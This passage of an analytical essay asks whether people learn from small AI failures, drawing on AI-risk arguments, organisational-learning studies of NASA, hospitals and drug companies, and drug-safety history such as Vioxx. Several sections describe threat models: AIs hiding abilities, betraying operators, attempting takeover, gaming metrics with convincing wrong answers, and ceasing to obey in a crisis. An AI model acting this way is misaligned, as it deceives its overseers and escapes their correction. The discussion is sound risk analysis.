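The comparison with alchemists is a little unfair, because people often fix things they do not understand. The Royal Navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice for decades before anyone knew about vitamin C. But it later switched to lime juice, which contains much less of the vitamin, and scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875. A remedy that nobody understands can work well until conditions change. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they expect conditions to change more than they ever have.

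Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the COVID-19 pandemic. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or easier to spread. Researchers still dispute whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which involve few scientists and, in their view, have brought almost no benefit. As of August 2025, most of this research continued around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Because nobody has established that there was a leak, the pandemic is better evidence of how people treat ambiguous warnings than of how they treat clear ones, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the warnings from AI to be ambiguous too.

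They concede that a shock can also produce a harsh response to something only loosely related to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence if they had prepared for it. This concession is important because it means the lesson people draw from a shock depends partly on which plans are ready when it comes, and people can prepare plans in advance.

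Christiano replies that whether this break exists is an empirical question, and that it probably does not. Developers keep training an AI as its ability gradually increases, so they can keep correcting it along the way. He also doubts that an AI would hide its abilities until it had a chance to use them, because training favours systems that do impressive things. Before any AI could design the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's scenarios, another would have done something slightly less impressive in public. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which is mostly critical of him, summarises his expectation that each advance will be small and that several organisations will adopt it before the next one arrives. If so, working with each generation of AI is reasonable practice for handling the next.

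Christiano concedes that there may never be an obvious alarm, and that AI could go from having large effects to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, or possibly months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that progress that fast would by default leave no time for slow trial and error. Christiano also expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. If the dangerous faults do not affect customers, market pressure will not force anyone to correct them until it is too late.

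Another critical essay, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that ran safely and the spacecraft that came home. They compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a reward but the top rung explodes and kills everyone. The essay replies that experience with AI so far does not support this picture. That is true, but experience on the lower rungs would be the same whether or not the top one was going to explode.

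A comment on the same essay describes a case between the two positions. An AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expected stronger AIs to appear soon and saw no better opportunity coming. If it failed, people would have a warning shot about AI takeover itself. But an AI that was 95% sure of success would still be in a situation that no earlier AI had faced.

Whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones probably depends on the fault. A correction that stops a weak model from inventing court cases has a fair chance of working on a strong one, because that fault has little to do with whether the model could overpower anyone. But whether a model would betray its operators may depend heavily on whether it could get away with it. Most scattered everyday errors are more like inventing court cases, so people can learn from them how reliable a model is but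 almost nothing about what it would do with power.

Researchers could test for a break by correcting a fault in one model, writing down how well they expect the correction to work in a much more capable one, and then checking. If their predictions kept succeeding across large jumps in ability, the case for a break would weaken. Yudkowsky and Soares could still answer each time that the new model was too weak to count, and they would be right until a model was strong enough. These tests can therefore narrow their claim but never quite refute it. Their prediction about wrong lessons is easier to check. Lasting limits on much stronger AI after a disaster caused by a weak one would count against it, especially if few officials had wanted such limits beforehand.

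### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, an abrupt event on a huge scale kills everyone or does damage that humanity cannot repair. On the accumulative route, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken the economy, political institutions and people's trust in one another, until a further shock, which can be modest, causes a collapse. This second route requires neither a superintelligence nor a single fatal mistake. Kasirzadeh compares it to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

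Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040, when fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices such as mirrors and refrigerators. People first take these for isolated breaches, but networks of hijacked devices later attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Society could perhaps manage any of these problems alone, but each leaves it less able to deal with the others. She allows for partial recoveries even as the whole system becomes more fragile. Those recoveries could be very misleading, because each would give people good reason to think that trial and error was working.

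In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a decline that might never end in a collapse. He argues that AI will make people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, which are often poor substitutes for what they want. A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime, or by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. AI systems could try a vast number of strategies and keep whatever improves the figures. For a while people would notice the tricks and choose better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for anyone to keep doing this. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether life was improving.

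On this view, trial and error causes part of the damage, because it corrects only the failures people count. A chatbot company that counts complaints will learn to reduce them. It can do that by giving better answers or by giving wrong answers that sound more convincing, and the complaint figures will look the same in both cases.

Christiano also considers a more violent ending, in which many AI systems that have been quietly gaining influence fail or stop obeying during a war or some other crisis. Societies could guard against this by depending less on automation, but that might be very expensive, and they may not do it without a clear warning. He adds that if they are good at fixing small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Similarly, putting out every small forest fire lets dead wood build up, which can feed a much larger fire.

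Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point to what they think is a less visible reason: these systems need people to do the work. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer purchases account for about 70%. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, those needs would weaken. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

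People might well notice this and still fail to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of important decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that insist on human control to lose out to competitors. A company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. Fixing a problem in one area can also do damage in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food and rent, but they rely on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on them.

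Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even grow richer while they lose influence over what happens, so the usual economic figures look excellent. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in a wealthy economy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Going back could be very hard in either case, for a reason Christiano gave in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs as people, will oppose taking it back.

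Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an incident, because each AI could be doing exactly what its operator asked. If a bank replaces its loan officers with a model, and a ministry lets another model draft its regulations, both could be pleased with the results and have no failure to report. Even a perfect system for reporting AI incidents could therefore miss gradual disempowerment completely.

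But people can measure even a slow change. Suppose people hand over 2% of their remaining decisions to AI every year. They will have given up about half after 34 years. A survey with a margin of error of three percentage points would probably miss the change in any single year, but it would easily detect the loss of about 18% after ten years. This only works, though, if someone starts measuring early and keeps measuring the same thing.

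Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what proportion of major corporate decisions they make. For culture, they suggest measuring how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from AI, and for politics, how complicated laws become and how far governments use AI to write them. Some of these measures are crude. Laws, for example, were becoming hard to read long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody yet knows how to tell helpful assistance from a real loss of influence, or at what point the loss becomes critical. Kasirzadeh proposes that experts set thresholds using risk assessments and past trends and revise them as conditions change, but does not say where they should be.

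People can learn from measurements that they are losing influence, but they still have to act. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. Christiano's worry about measures also applies, because once a government promises to keep human control above a certain level, its officials have a reason to make the measurements look good.

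Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people will resist much more than these accounts allow. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that would hold it back. People act on what they believe is happening, so a sound bank will fail if enough customers believe it is about to and withdraw their money. Workers who believe that AI is about to replace them may likewise organise against it well before it can.

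This is a good objection to any forecast in which society drifts into ruin without resisting. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and changes in social norms at length, or to Christiano, who expects popular movements for reform. They predict that resistance will be too weak or badly aimed, and Jedlička does not show otherwise. Jedlička also does not promise that resistance will make anyone safer, since the paper's main conclusion is that the gravest disruptions may come from people's reactions to the AI they expect. Still, a serious political conflict over AI would at least provide the definite moment that Christiano's story lacks.

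The clearest evidence against accumulation would be an industry that had handed important decisions to AI, saw that people were losing control, and took the decisions back at real expense without a disaster to prompt it. That would make it much harder to argue that gradual harms never compel a response. Measures of human influence that held steady for years while the use of AI grew would also be evidence against accumulation. For Kasirzadeh's version, the most useful measure is recovery time. If hospitals, banks and power grids recovered from each AI-related disruption faster than from the one before, they would be gaining the resilience that Wildavsky hoped for. To find out, someone would have to time those recoveries from the beginning, including those from disruptions too small to make the news.

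## Do organisations learn from small failures? What the studies measured

Wildavsky assumed that people correct the failures they survive, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to suppress the symptom and carry on. Management researchers have studied what organisations do after a failure for decades, mostly in fields where failures are easy to count. Some of their best-known results may be statistical artefacts.

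### Rocket launches

In 2002, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster rocket. The shuttle completed its mission, and NASA barely investigated. Foam broke off again when Columbia launched in January 2003, and this time it damaged the shuttle so badly that it broke up on its way home with seven people aboard. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai attribute the difference to NASA having counted the Atlantis flight as a success.

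In 2010, Madsen and Desai published a study of more than 4,600 orbital launches by companies and government programmes in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 (about 9%) failed. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's past record affected its chance of failure on the next launch. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not, while organisations seemed to learn very little from past successes. The model also allowed for knowledge fading over time, and Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates continued, organisations would lose half of what they had learned in about six years for failures and about eight months for successes.

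The size of the failure also mattered. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, summarise research on airlines, mines and rocket launches as showing that worse failures push organisations harder to learn. Madsen and Desai found that organisations got little new knowledge from near misses and small failures. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advises managers to analyse small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major ones. The advice is sensible, but the organisations in his own data mostly didn't do this. If Madsen and Desai are right, people have more reason to expect to learn from a warning shot than from thousands of wrong answers.

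### The same result from random numbers

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, doubt the method that Madsen and Desai and several other teams used. It estimates the chance of failure from two running totals:

chance of failure = a + b × (successes so far) + c × (failures so far)

If c is negative, a failure becomes less likely as past failures accumulate, and researchers usually conclude that the organisation has learned from them.

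Bennett and Snyder tested the method on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure whatever had happened before. No learning was possible, so the true values of b and c were zero. In the example they print, six attempts failed. The method estimated that each past failure cut the chance of another by about 3.1 percentage points and that each past success raised the chance of failure by 0.014 points. Both estimates passed the usual test of statistical significance, even though a 1% chance of failure cannot fall by 3.1 points.

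They then repeated the exercise 1,000 times and report that the correct answer, zero, would occur less than 1% of the time. The 1% figure probably refers to how rarely the estimates came out near zero, since Bennett and Snyder also write that results were statistically significant closer to half the time. A sound test would give a false alarm in about 5% of runs.

It is easiest to see why this happens by grouping attempts according to how many failures came before them. Here is an invented run of 15 attempts:

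| Failures so far | Attempts, in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | success, success, success, success, failure |
| 1 | success, success, failure |
| 2 | success, success, success, success, failure |
| 3 | success, success |

Every group except the last ends with its only failure, because a failure starts the next group. That failure therefore always comes when the group's count of past successes is highest, so among attempts with the same number of past failures, successes seem to lead to failure. But the risk is constant throughout the run, so something in the equation has to offset this false rise. The offset appears in c, as if each failure had made the next one less likely.

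The second problem is that a failure caused by bad luck stays in a running total permanently, so the total drifts instead of settling around an average. The standard thresholds for significance are valid only if the total does not drift. Bennett and Snyder compare using them anyway to checking whether water is boiling by looking up a Fahrenheit temperature on a Celsius chart.

They suggest counting only recent failures. In simulated data, this method detected learning when each failure among the last five attempts lowered the risk of another, and its estimates averaged zero when there was no learning. They then analysed records of more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011, in which about 1% of patients died within a day. The old method seemed to show that transplant centres learned from these deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one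 it produced from random data.

With the new method, Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence of learning. After a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day, an increase of roughly 70%, although the estimate is imprecise. Deaths further back made no clear difference. A temporary problem at the centre, such as a week of short staffing, might explain two deaths in a row. It seems unlikely that the first death made the surgeons worse.

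Bennett and Snyder's test looks back over ten operations at most, so it could miss learning at a centre that spent a year redesigning its procedures after a death. They say they have not shown that organisations never learn from failure, and they acknowledge that some earlier studies may contain adjustments that reduce the bias.

One result is in the opposite direction to the bias. According to Bennett and Snyder, a 2013 study of heart surgeons found that surgeons did better after their own successes and worse after their own failures. But Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, say the same study showed that surgeons improved after their own failures. The 2013 study's title, "Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure", fits Bennett and Snyder's reading better.

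Madsen and Desai appear not to have published a reply. Their figures for how long knowledge lasts came from the same kind of model, so those figures are in doubt too. As a rough outside check, Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail and that the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. This may suggest that failures have not taught launch organisations a great deal, but new companies keep arriving with untested rockets, so the average could stay flat even while each company improved.

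### Nurses who solved the same problem every day

Researchers can avoid some of these statistical problems by watching people work. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. All but one of the hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, according to Psych Safety's summary of the same name. Tucker and Edmondson recorded 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Most were minor obstacles such as missing supplies, broken equipment or incomplete information, and only 14% were errors, meaning that somebody did a task wrongly.

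The nurses were very good at working around problems. If linen ran short, they borrowed some from another unit, and if a new patient's medication instructions were unclear, they found the doctor and asked. Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) describes how, when security tags fell off newborn babies' ankles, nurses searched the nursery until they found them, and did the same the next time. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving, which means getting what the task needs without addressing the cause. Second-order problem solving means addressing the cause, or at least telling someone who could.

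*Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, a PSQH article for people who work on patient safety, reports that 93% of nurses' responses to problems in this line of research were quick fixes. In the other 7%, nurses mostly told someone about the problem, and somebody changed the system in only one instance. The nurses had little time, their colleagues valued self-reliance, and a nurse who reported every small fault risked being seen as a complainer. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette that there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures".

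This study is small and more than twenty years old. But Tucker and Edmondson mostly chose hospitals with good reputations, and worse hospitals would probably do no better. The experienced nurses, who were the most skilled staff, also did the most to hide the problem because they were especially quick at working around it.

People who use AI probably behave much like the nurses. Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot rewords the question, and a programmer whose AI agent deletes a file restores it from a backup. Both then carry on working, and neither is likely to report the problem to the company. An AI company has an advantage over a hospital because it can record both versions of the question, but someone there still has to realise that the user reworded it because the first answer was poor.

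### When a near miss looks like a success

Unlike the nurses, who knew that something had gone wrong, people may conclude after a near miss that everything went right. In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and people who worked for NASA to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

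In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same figures on how often something failed, but told only one group about earlier near misses. People in that group tended to choose the riskier option, and the danger felt smaller to them.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, drew attention to a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. It found that people who think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time, while those who think of it as a disaster that almost happened become more careful. An organisation could therefore learn more from the same events just by describing them differently, though a laboratory experiment cannot show how long the effect would last in an office with deadlines.

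It is reasonable to take some comfort from a safe outcome. The mistake is to take too much. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one. Suppose that each flight had really had a 1 in 25 chance of ending in disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights would still have been about 38%:

0.96^24 ≈ 0.38

The record looked impressive, but it could not distinguish a safe shuttle from one that no airline would have been allowed to fly.

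NASA also had more direct evidence from the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in a booster rocket joint destroyed Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to these seals as early as the second shuttle flight. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how they came to accept it. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with less, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage was unusually bad, but it happened in circumstances they thought too odd to recur. Eventually there was so much damage that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

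She does not think that managers hid the O-ring problem, since everyone at NASA knew about it. Before each launch, the agency held a four-level review that was open to all and meant to be adversarial. But senior officials depended on the engineers' own analysis, so each level passed on the judgement that the damage was acceptable. NASA stopped flights for faults that clearly threatened a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay the schedule to study an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

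Vaughan explains persuasively how people come to discount a warning, and the thousands of close passes near Washington's airport suggest that this happens outside NASA too. But she chose cases that ended in disaster, and she does not count the many oddities that organisations running complicated machines accept without anyone being hurt. Without that count, nobody can say how often accepting a strange result is a mistake. An AI company faces the same difficulty. Its models behave oddly every day, and it could not stop work to investigate each case.

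### How the lesson fades

An organisation that reacts to a failure may not stay careful. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in that period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. These errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a new drug approved and having to add a prominent new warning to a label.

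After such an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety. The shift later weakened as other priorities returned, and the companies became more prone to another error. Staff who remembered the error left, new executives arrived, investors grew impatient, and a long period without trouble made people complacent. Polidoro says that no data point supported the idea that a company could focus equally on safety and its other goals.

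These are measures of attention, so they don't show whether patients became safer. The changes could also have other causes. A company that has just lost a drug may file fewer patents because it has less money, and it may run more trials because a regulator requires them. When the money returns and the trials end, the figures would move back even if nobody had learned or forgotten anything.

Vaughan reports that after Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, included engineers at every level of the launch review, and set up databases to track faults over time. It also hired more safety staff. But the new safety office never got the direct authority that a presidential commission had recommended, and the safety offices at individual space centres depended on money from the activities they oversaw. Budget cuts then reduced the safety staff again, and NASA handed more of their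 work to contractors. Seventeen years after Challenger, the agency lost Columbia. It had treated foam damage as a maintenance problem since the first shuttle flight in 1981.

Haunschild and colleagues would call this forgetting. Vaughan thinks forgetting is only part of the explanation, because the White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget while expecting it to build the International Space Station on schedule. She also argues that NASA had learned an incomplete lesson. The commission had mostly blamed individuals and procedures, so NASA changed those and left the pressure to launch in place.

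The disagreement matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. Training and good records can help people remember an old accident, but they will do much less for people who remember it and have a launch date to meet. Both problems are common at AI companies, which have fast-growing staffs and strong commercial reasons to release the next model soon.

Vaughan cautions against judging NASA's reforms by hindsight, because everyone knows they did not prevent the loss of Columbia but nobody can list the accidents they did prevent. Similarly, when an AI company quietly fixes a fault before it hurts anyone, nobody can list the accidents that the fix prevented.

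### The same habits at AI developers

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers are repeating many of these mistakes. They think developers too often treat a good AUC, a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two groups, as proof of safety, although a model with an excellent score can do harm when people use it for real decisions. They also write that companies reward staff for releases, give safety reviewers no power to stop a release, and let experimental versions become infrastructure that others depend on. NASA similarly declared the shuttle "operational" after four flights, although every mission was still partly an experiment.

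Organisations also have a habit of leaving the last check to a person and then blaming that person. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and a nurse fails to notice, the hospital can record a nursing error. That makes learning harder because the record gives the wrong cause.

Kroll and colleagues draw their examples from documented cases. In one, a company built a model to find patients who needed extra care, using past medical spending to measure how ill they were. Because less is spent on Black patients in the United States for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but still missed it. Kroll and colleagues also cite Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, who testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram and the mental health of teenage girls. A Meta executive had named her conference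 room "Only Good News".

These cases show that the old habits exist in the technology industry, but not how common they are. Kroll and colleagues did not survey AI developers or compare them with other firms, and several of their examples concern social media or older prediction models. Their paper is most useful as a list of things to look for inside a frontier AI company.

Site reliability engineering, a discipline at large internet companies, is a good counterexample. Engineers agree with managers in advance on how much failure is acceptable. A service that is meant to work 99.9% of the time, for example, can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up this "error budget", the engineers can hold back new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can overrule them, but this is deliberately made difficult, and someone has to write up what happened. Many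 small failures therefore add up to one definite event, the budget running out, which people have already agreed to act on.

Kroll and colleagues admit that this works largely because a reputation for reliability is worth money to the company. An outage is also easy to detect, whereas a chatbot that confidently gives someone the wrong visa deadline is still running, so its mistake would use up none of the 43 minutes. A company could set a similar budget for wrong answers, but it would first need a trustworthy way to count them.

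### Which failures lead to correction

Dahlin and colleagues compare fields that have learned at very different rates. Over about 25 years, the risk of dying in a car accident fell by half and the risk of train accidents fell by 70%. Published estimates of the risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. New definitions and better counting explain part of that rise, and other researchers dispute the numbers, but Dahlin and colleagues see little or no improvement in hospitals.

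They think the difference is partly due to how well an outcome reveals the quality of the work. A derailed train is a clear failure, but a patient may die despite perfect care or recover despite a serious mistake. They call that kind of recovery a spurious success. AI advice is more like medicine. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad tax advice may never be audited, and will remember the chatbot as helpful.

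Schulze, Barlow and Angus draw a similar distinction in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*. They accept that organisations learn from failure when failures are rare and their causes are fairly clear, but think it uncertain whether they learn when failures are common and their causes ambiguous. Scattered AI errors are common and have ambiguous causes. Bennett and Snyder's criticism also makes the evidence for learning from rare, clear failures weaker than Schulze and colleagues suggest.

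The evidence is therefore good that organisations respond to severe, public and expensive failures, but it is less clear how much safer the response makes them. The evidence on small failures is thinner but more consistent, since the nurses, the launch organisations and Dillon and Tinsley's participants all tended to pass over them. An AI company's staff will probably do the same unless the company has decided beforehand who will collect small failures and how many should delay a release.

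Nobody has a reliable figure for how long a correction lasts. The six-year half-life comes from a disputed model, and the drug companies' caution is an indirect measure. NASA's reforms weakened well within 17 years, but that is one agency. Several years seems a reasonable guess for a serious failure. In aviation or medicine that would be worryingly short, because the same aircraft and drugs stay in use for decades. At a company that replaces its model every four months, five years of caution would cover about 15 models, if the company stayed just as careful when a competitor released something better.

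## Can scattered harms be noticed? The record of drug safety

Drug regulators have been collecting reports of scattered harms for more than sixty years. A dangerous drug injures one patient at a time, often in different towns, so each doctor may see only one case, much as each chatbot user sees only one wrong answer. Doctors recognised some dangerous drugs quickly but kept prescribing others for years while the evidence accumulated. How quickly they recognised the danger depended more on how strange the injury looked than on how many people the drug hurt.

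### Injuries that looked strange

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide for sore throats and other infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and nobody at the company had tested the mixture on animals. Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, saw several patients die of kidney failure soon after taking it. They alerted the American Medical Association, whose chemists found the poison. More than 100 people died, about a third of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, recovered most of the stock within weeks. It had the legal power to do so only because the product was mislabelled, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one contained none.

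Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that the drug law of 1906 let the government remove a product from sale but not review it beforehand. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

The West German company Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, many with hands or feet attached almost directly to the body. Most doctors had never seen this kind of defect. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, independently linked the defects to the drug, and Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany that November. Finding the link took four years even though the injury was so distinctive, partly because the damage appeared months after the mother took the drug.

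The United States largely escaped thalidomide's harms because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. Congress still tightened the law in 1962, requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked, even though the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous. Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years on a drug bill, mainly because of high prices, and it was ready when thalidomide alarmed the public.

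Other countries turned to spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, users or firms choose to send in reports of suspected harm. The Netherlands, Britain and Denmark started the first national schemes in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists' Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an international programme. Britain's Yellow Card Scheme dates from 1964. Its founders meant it to give early warning of unexpected reactions, according to Trust the Evidence's *The System for Reporting Adverse Drug Reactions should come with a Warning*.

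### Finding a pattern in the reports

The WHO's collection, VigiBase, held more than nine million reports by 2010, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The number of reports about a drug means little by itself, because a popular drug attracts more of them and nobody sends in a report when a patient feels fine. Analysts therefore compare shares. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) takes the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular illness and divides it by the same share for all other drugs:

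PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Suppose a million people take a new arthritis drug for a year. It causes 100 cases of a rare liver failure. It also doubles their risk of a heart attack from 1% to 2%, so they have 20,000 heart attacks instead of 10,000. Doctors report 40 of the liver failures, because they hardly ever see one and wonder whether the new drug caused it. They report only 20 of the heart attacks, because a heart attack in an elderly patient needs no special explanation. Including reports of other problems, they send in 2,000 reports about the drug.

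| Number of reports | Liver failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| a: this illness, this drug | 40 | 20 |
| b: any other illness, this drug | 1,960 | 1,980 |
| c: this illness, all other drugs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| d: any other illness, all other drugs | 999,000 | 990,000 |
| PRR | 20 | 1 |

Analysts usually investigate a ratio of 2 or more if it is based on at least three reports, so they would investigate the 100 liver failures and pass over the 10,000 extra heart attacks. If the drug had been harmless to the heart, doctors would have reported about 10 heart attacks and the ratio would have been about 0.5. The doubling is therefore in the data, but nobody can see it without knowing that baseline.

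Doctors don't report most adverse drug reactions. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that checked reporting schemes against more thorough monitoring. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

Heavy under-reporting need not distort the ratio. If doctors reported 6% of every kind of reaction, a and b would shrink together and the shares would stay the same. The ratio fails when doctors report one illness far more readily than another, as they did with the liver failures. A distinctive injury can also be noticed even when few doctors report it. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away. Only 4% of 674 cases,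 or about 27, reached the national programme. Because the illness is very rare, a few such reports about one new drug would be enough to worry an analyst.

### Vioxx, from the first trial to the withdrawal

The FDA approved rofecoxib on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Merck sold it as Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that would be easier on the stomach than older drugs. To demonstrate this, it ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The Vioxx patients had less stomach trouble. But 0.4% of them had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients, according to Public Citizen's *Petition to Withdraw Celecoxib & Valdecoxib*. Patadia and colleagues give 0.5% and 0.1% for the results that the FDA received in June 2000. By either account, at most about 20 Vioxx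 patients had heart attacks, compared with about 4 naproxen patients.

Nobody in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the published report credited naproxen. That explanation had some basis, because naproxen slows blood clotting somewhat, as aspirin does. But aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third of heart attacks in people at high risk, and naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters to explain the difference between the two groups.

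Researchers raised concerns in medical journals from 2001, and Merck added a warning to the label in April 2002. Evidence was also building up in separate trials, but nobody was publicly combining their results. By June 2001, patients on Vioxx across Merck's placebo-controlled trials had a 35% higher rate of death or serious clotting events, though the result was barely statistically significant. After the withdrawal, Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled 18 randomised trials and also found more heart attacks with Vioxx, according to a summary in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*.

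Merck got its decisive evidence from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps. According to Karha and Topol, about 2,600 people with no history of heart disease were to take Vioxx or a placebo for three years. *Effects of Chronic Pain Medications on Cardiovascular Health* reports 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients per year on Vioxx, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than four years after the FDA had received the VIGOR results. The company denied any misconduct. Writing on its behalf in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) said it had given balanced information about the risks.

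Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. David Graham, a safety specialist at the FDA, first estimated 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). He and his colleagues later published an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Based on Merck's trials, they assumed that the standard dose doubled the risk and that the high dose multiplied it by five.

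Their own data suggest smaller effects. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), they compared patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health organisation. The odds of serious heart disease were 47% higher on standard-dose Vioxx than on celecoxib, a similar painkiller, and about three and a half times as high on high-dose Vioxx. The standard-dose result narrowly missed statistical significance. Using these figures in the same calculation would cut the national estimate by almost half. The study also found that naproxen did not protect the heart, which undermined the original explanation of VIGOR.

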